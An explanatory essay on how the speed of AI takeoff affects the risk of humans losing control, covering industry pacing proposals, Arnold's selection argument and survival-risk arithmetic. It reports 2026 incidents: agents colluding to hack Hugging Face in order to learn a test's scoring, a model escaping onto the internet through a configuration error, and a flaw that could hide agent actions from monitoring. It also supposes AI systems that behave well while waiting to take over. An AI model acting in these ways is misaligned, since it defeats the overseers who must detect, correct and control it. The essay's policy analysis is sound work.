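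Agreements between governments can take decades. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. A takeoff that lasted decades might leave time for a similar treaty on AI. If it lasted five years, governments would have to move much faster than they did on nuclear weapons.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should create some of this time by slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

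### What people did with the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

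A week's delay in detection does little harm when the intruders are after a test score, but it would be far more serious if they were copying themselves to computers that OpenAI couldn't switch off. An AI that doubled its number of copies every day would have had about 500 times as many by the time OpenAI found out.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most.

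Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

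Supporters of a slow takeoff can be encouraged that the failures came while AI was still fairly weak, and that OpenAI stopped training and improved its defences. But even after the attack in July, OpenAI didn't prevent the escape in September. We also know only about the failures that somebody noticed.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They point out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down don't yet exist.

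Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. The company has also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. After training each new model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research on the next one.

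These losses matter in a close race, but they are small compared with the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the company would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before.

Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement. That would allow at most four to six such generations a year. It would prevent a takeoff within days, but it wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve on the last.

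On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor their models reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

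The response so far is voluntary and partial. Anthropic chose to delay training, and nobody could have forced a rival to do the same. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release new models, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic released two in November, the month it had planned to start training the next one.

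*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

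The fear of losing the race to China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, even without an agreement with China. If so, American companies could take more time than they are taking.

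### People could lose control before growth speeds up

People may also have less time than the pace of economic change suggests. Kokotajlo expects humanity to pass the point of no return gradually rather than on a single day, and thinks this could happen years before world economic growth accelerates.

Advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the loss of human control, but perhaps not the same advances, and each would follow after its own delay. A technology raises growth only after companies buy it and reorganise their work around it, and growth can even slow at first while they pay for the change. An AI trying to take control might only need to neutralise its opponents, which could take much less time. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why they would require the same AI abilities and follow after the same delay.

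Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still growing at roughly its old rate. Growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. For many of the people the Europeans conquered, the point of no return had passed more than a century earlier. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, since AI may differ from the colonial empires in important ways.

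Christiano was not convinced when they discussed it. He expects companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than they did with earlier technologies, so each generation could affect the economy before a much better one arrived. In that case people would see growth accelerate while they still had control, but they would also be getting richer from AI, which could make them less willing to stop it.

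Humans could also lose control late in a slow takeoff. As discussed earlier, an AI might do better to wait until robots could replace its human workers before taking control. People would then see years of good behaviour and might take it as evidence that the AI was safe.

Trial and error wouldn't necessarily expose such an AI. Suppose developers test 100 AI systems, ten of which have hostile aims, and the tests identify eight of the ten. Repeating the same tests for ten years would not find the other two, because the tests can't detect them, and people could come to trust those two systems in the meantime.

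### States that no longer need their people

People could lose control even if no AI planned a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

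Each step in replacing people with AI may seem sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers could lose business to one that replaces them with faster and cheaper AI, and a government that insists on human officials could fall behind its rivals. The losses also reinforce one another. People without wages have less money for political campaigns, so they find it harder to get laws that protect their income. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, it may persuade them that they don't need such laws.

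Binder similarly argues that a government that needs neither workers nor soldiers can ignore its people. As an invented example, suppose that half of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages and half from taxes on machines. A general strike could cost it half its revenue. If revenue from machines grew 20-fold while wages stayed the same, a strike would cost it less than 5 per cent.

Humans carried out the worst abuses of colonialism without AI, but soldiers have sometimes protected people by refusing to fight them. In the Russian Revolution of February 1917, much of the Petrograd garrison refused to fire on the crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. An army of obedient robots would remove that protection, even if a human gave the orders. For this reason, one reader of an essay by Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AI controlled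 by a few people could be disastrous for everyone else.

Some countries already get a lot of money from industries that need few workers. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on taxing wages. A slow takeoff would give other countries time to strengthen theirs. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, police its streets and defend its borders.

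People who had lost their influence might still live comfortably for many years. They would be in danger once industry grew enough to take over their farmland or overheat the planet. If they could no longer strike, vote out a government or resist its army, they would have no way to limit that growth.

### Why a smooth takeoff might still end badly

Arnold accepts much more optimistic assumptions and still reaches a bleak conclusion. He imagines a takeoff in which superintelligence is somewhat kind, researchers learn useful lessons from experiments on weaker AI, and AI defences stop dangerous systems before they spread. Humans keep something like property rights, and an agreement protects Earth. But nobody halts AI development worldwide or completely solves the problem of giving AI the right goals.

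His argument runs as follows:

1. People and AI systems can easily copy and modify digital minds.
2. At least some of these minds try to spread and take resources as quickly as possible. Arnold calls them "grabby".
3. Their successors inherit this tendency, and those that gather more resources produce more successors.
4. The unclaimed resources of the solar system eventually run out, while other AI systems have already taken or are fighting over those farther away.
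5. No single authority is strong enough to stop the competition.
6. Natural selection then favours whatever helps a mind gain resources, and concern for humans doesn't help.

Arnold guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years of such a takeoff, although he considers 80 years very unrealistic. His guess includes cases where humanity slowly dies out, people become software without clearly agreeing to it, or people have to change so much to keep up that they lose their humanity.

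Selection could act quickly because AI generations might be short. Suppose one AI lineage in a million is grabby and gains 10 per cent on the others in each generation. It would be as large as all the others combined after about 145 generations. That would take about 3,600 years if a generation lasted 25 years, roughly as it does for humans, but only about 12 years if it lasted a month.

Arnold illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a computer game in which the player builds factories on a planet inhabited by insect-like creatures. He tried not to harm them, but the only oil fields he could find were in the middle of one of their colonies. He left the colony alone and found oil elsewhere after a long search. But he could easily imagine a less scrupulous player, or one whose life was at stake, clearing the colony away.

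His argument is weaker if an AI could spare humans by giving up almost none of its resources, as it could if it controlled a whole Dyson swarm. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Suppose two such AI lineages differed only in whether they left Earth that light, and each generation lasted a day. The lineage that took the light would need about six million years to nearly triple in size relative to the other.

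But a small lineage would gain much more. If an AI held a billionth of the Sun's output, it could increase its energy by nearly half by taking the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth would therefore be safe only if stronger AI systems stopped smaller ones from taking it, and stayed willing to do so however much they changed.

They might agree to do this. Another reader of Arnold's essay would be moderately surprised if superintelligent systems never learned to coordinate well enough to avoid a wasteful struggle. Arnold accepts that an agreement would solve the problem, but only if the AI systems made it early enough, while they still cared about people or anything else of value. A year's delay could give them hundreds or thousands of years of thinking time and many generations of selection.

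Arnold has only moderate confidence in his conclusion and doubts that the takeoff will be this smooth. His argument also depends on competition continuing without an effective authority. If people or AI systems established an authority that reliably protected humans, the last two steps of his argument would fail.

### How small risks add up

Even a small risk to human survival becomes large if it never goes away. If r₁ is the risk of extinction in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second and so on, the chance of surviving N years is

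(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_N)

The table gives the result when the risk stays the same every year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the yearly risk of extinction to a tenth makes humanity last about ten times as long on average, but not forever. Humanity can last forever only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough.

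Suppose the risk of human extinction in year n is 1/(100 + n). It starts at about 1 per cent, falls to 0.5 per cent after a century and is below 0.1 per cent after a thousand years. The chance of surviving N years is then 100/(100 + N), which is 50 per cent after a century, 9 per cent after a thousand years and 1 per cent after ten thousand. The chance of survival approaches zero even though the risk falls every year.

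Now suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years. The chance of surviving never falls below about 75 per cent. The yearly risks add up to only about 0.29, whereas in the previous example the total grows without limit. As long as no single year brings certain extinction, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this total is finite.

These calculations assume that we know the yearly risk, but we don't. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 1 per cent. A constant risk equal to the average, 0.5 per cent, would leave less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. But the actual chance would be about 50 per cent, because in half the cases there is no risk. Humans could therefore face a high risk during takeoff and still have a good chance of long-run survival, provided that they might solve the problem permanently.

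A slow takeoff could help humans find a permanent solution. If they didn't find one, the risk would continue after the takeoff ended, and slowness would only have postponed the loss.

### How slowness could add to the danger

A longer takeoff gives more companies and countries time to build dangerous AI. If Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, a three-month takeoff could end before Chinese companies caught up. In a ten-year takeoff, they and many others would have advanced systems for most of that time. If ten developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk for that year would be almost 10 per cent.

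The competition would also last longer. For a few months, a company might resist pressure to cut corners, but it might give in after several years of losing customers to less careful rivals. More generations of AI would face replacement, and some might attempt a takeover before they were replaced. Armies would have more time to hand weapons over to AI.

A slow takeoff is safer overall only if the yearly risk is low enough to make up for the extra years. Suppose a fast takeoff carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, all of it within a few months. A takeoff lasting 30 years would be safer only if its average yearly risk was below about 0.74 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, humanity would have only a 55 per cent chance of surviving the 30 years, compared with 80 per cent in the fast takeoff.

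Having more developers could also make people safer, because the developers could study one another's failures and no single AI could easily overpower all the others. Most people who worry about AI would probably still choose the slower takeoff, since a fast one might give them no chance to correct mistakes, but they would have to use the extra years well.

### Reasons for optimism

People have made many dangerous technologies safer without a complete theory of how they could fail. One of Arnold's readers points out that nobody who saw a steam engine in 1712 could have planned for electricity, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and that trying to plan the whole future would probably have done harm. He supports dealing with each clear problem as it comes up. Another reader thinks AI systems could turn out to have the right goals even though developers might never be able to prove it.

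This approach works best when failures are visible and people survive them. The failures of 2026 met both conditions, but a successful takeover would not. Developers would have to learn enough from smaller failures of a different kind to prevent it.

Laws and property rights might also protect people. AI systems with different owners would need some way to make contracts and settle disputes. If they seized human property whenever they could, they would have less reason to trust one another. But they could create a legal system that protected only themselves. European settlers in North America, for example, respected one another's property while they took land from the people who already lived there.

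Other AI systems could defend humans. Amodei expects well-designed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. Defenders could search for software flaws, watch for hidden factories and stop dangerous systems before they spread. If ten defenders each had a 10 per cent chance of missing an attack, and their mistakes were unrelated, all ten would miss, on average, one attack in ten billion.

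Defenders that are copies of the same AI would probably make the same mistakes. If ten defenders shared a flaw, they could all miss the same one attack in ten. They might also cooperate with the attacker, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another in July. Defenders would be more useful if different developers built them by different methods and people could check their work.

### What a slow takeoff would need in addition

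The most important addition is a way to tell a safe AI from one that is waiting for a chance to act against humans. Since both would behave well, developers would need to see enough of a system's internal workings to detect hidden plans, and they would need to be able to do this before AI ran the robots, weapons and chip factories. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring the condition for passing its first threshold would be a step toward this if other companies accepted it.

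Somebody would also need the power to stop every leading developer. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training or release of a model that passed certain thresholds without matching safeguards. An American law would bind American companies, but an international agreement would need inspections or some other way to verify compliance. Regulators would have to act on incomplete evidence, because clear proof might arrive only when it was too late to act.

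People would need rights that didn't depend on their being useful. For example, they could own a share of the machines, or keep humans in control of the police and army. They would be in the best position to demand this while governments and companies still needed their work, which is a good reason not to wait until most jobs have gone.

The protection would then have to survive many generations of AI. Arnold thinks this would take an institution, or an AI, with extraordinary power and wisdom. An institution that strong could become a tyranny that nobody could remove, so people would have good reason to hesitate before creating it. It could also weaken over time. Suppose each AI generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of passing its commitment to protect humans on to the next. After a thousand generations, or 83 years at one generation a month, the chance that the commitment was still intact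 would be only 37 per cent. For people to be safe in the long run, each generation would have to be more reliable than the last at passing the commitment on.
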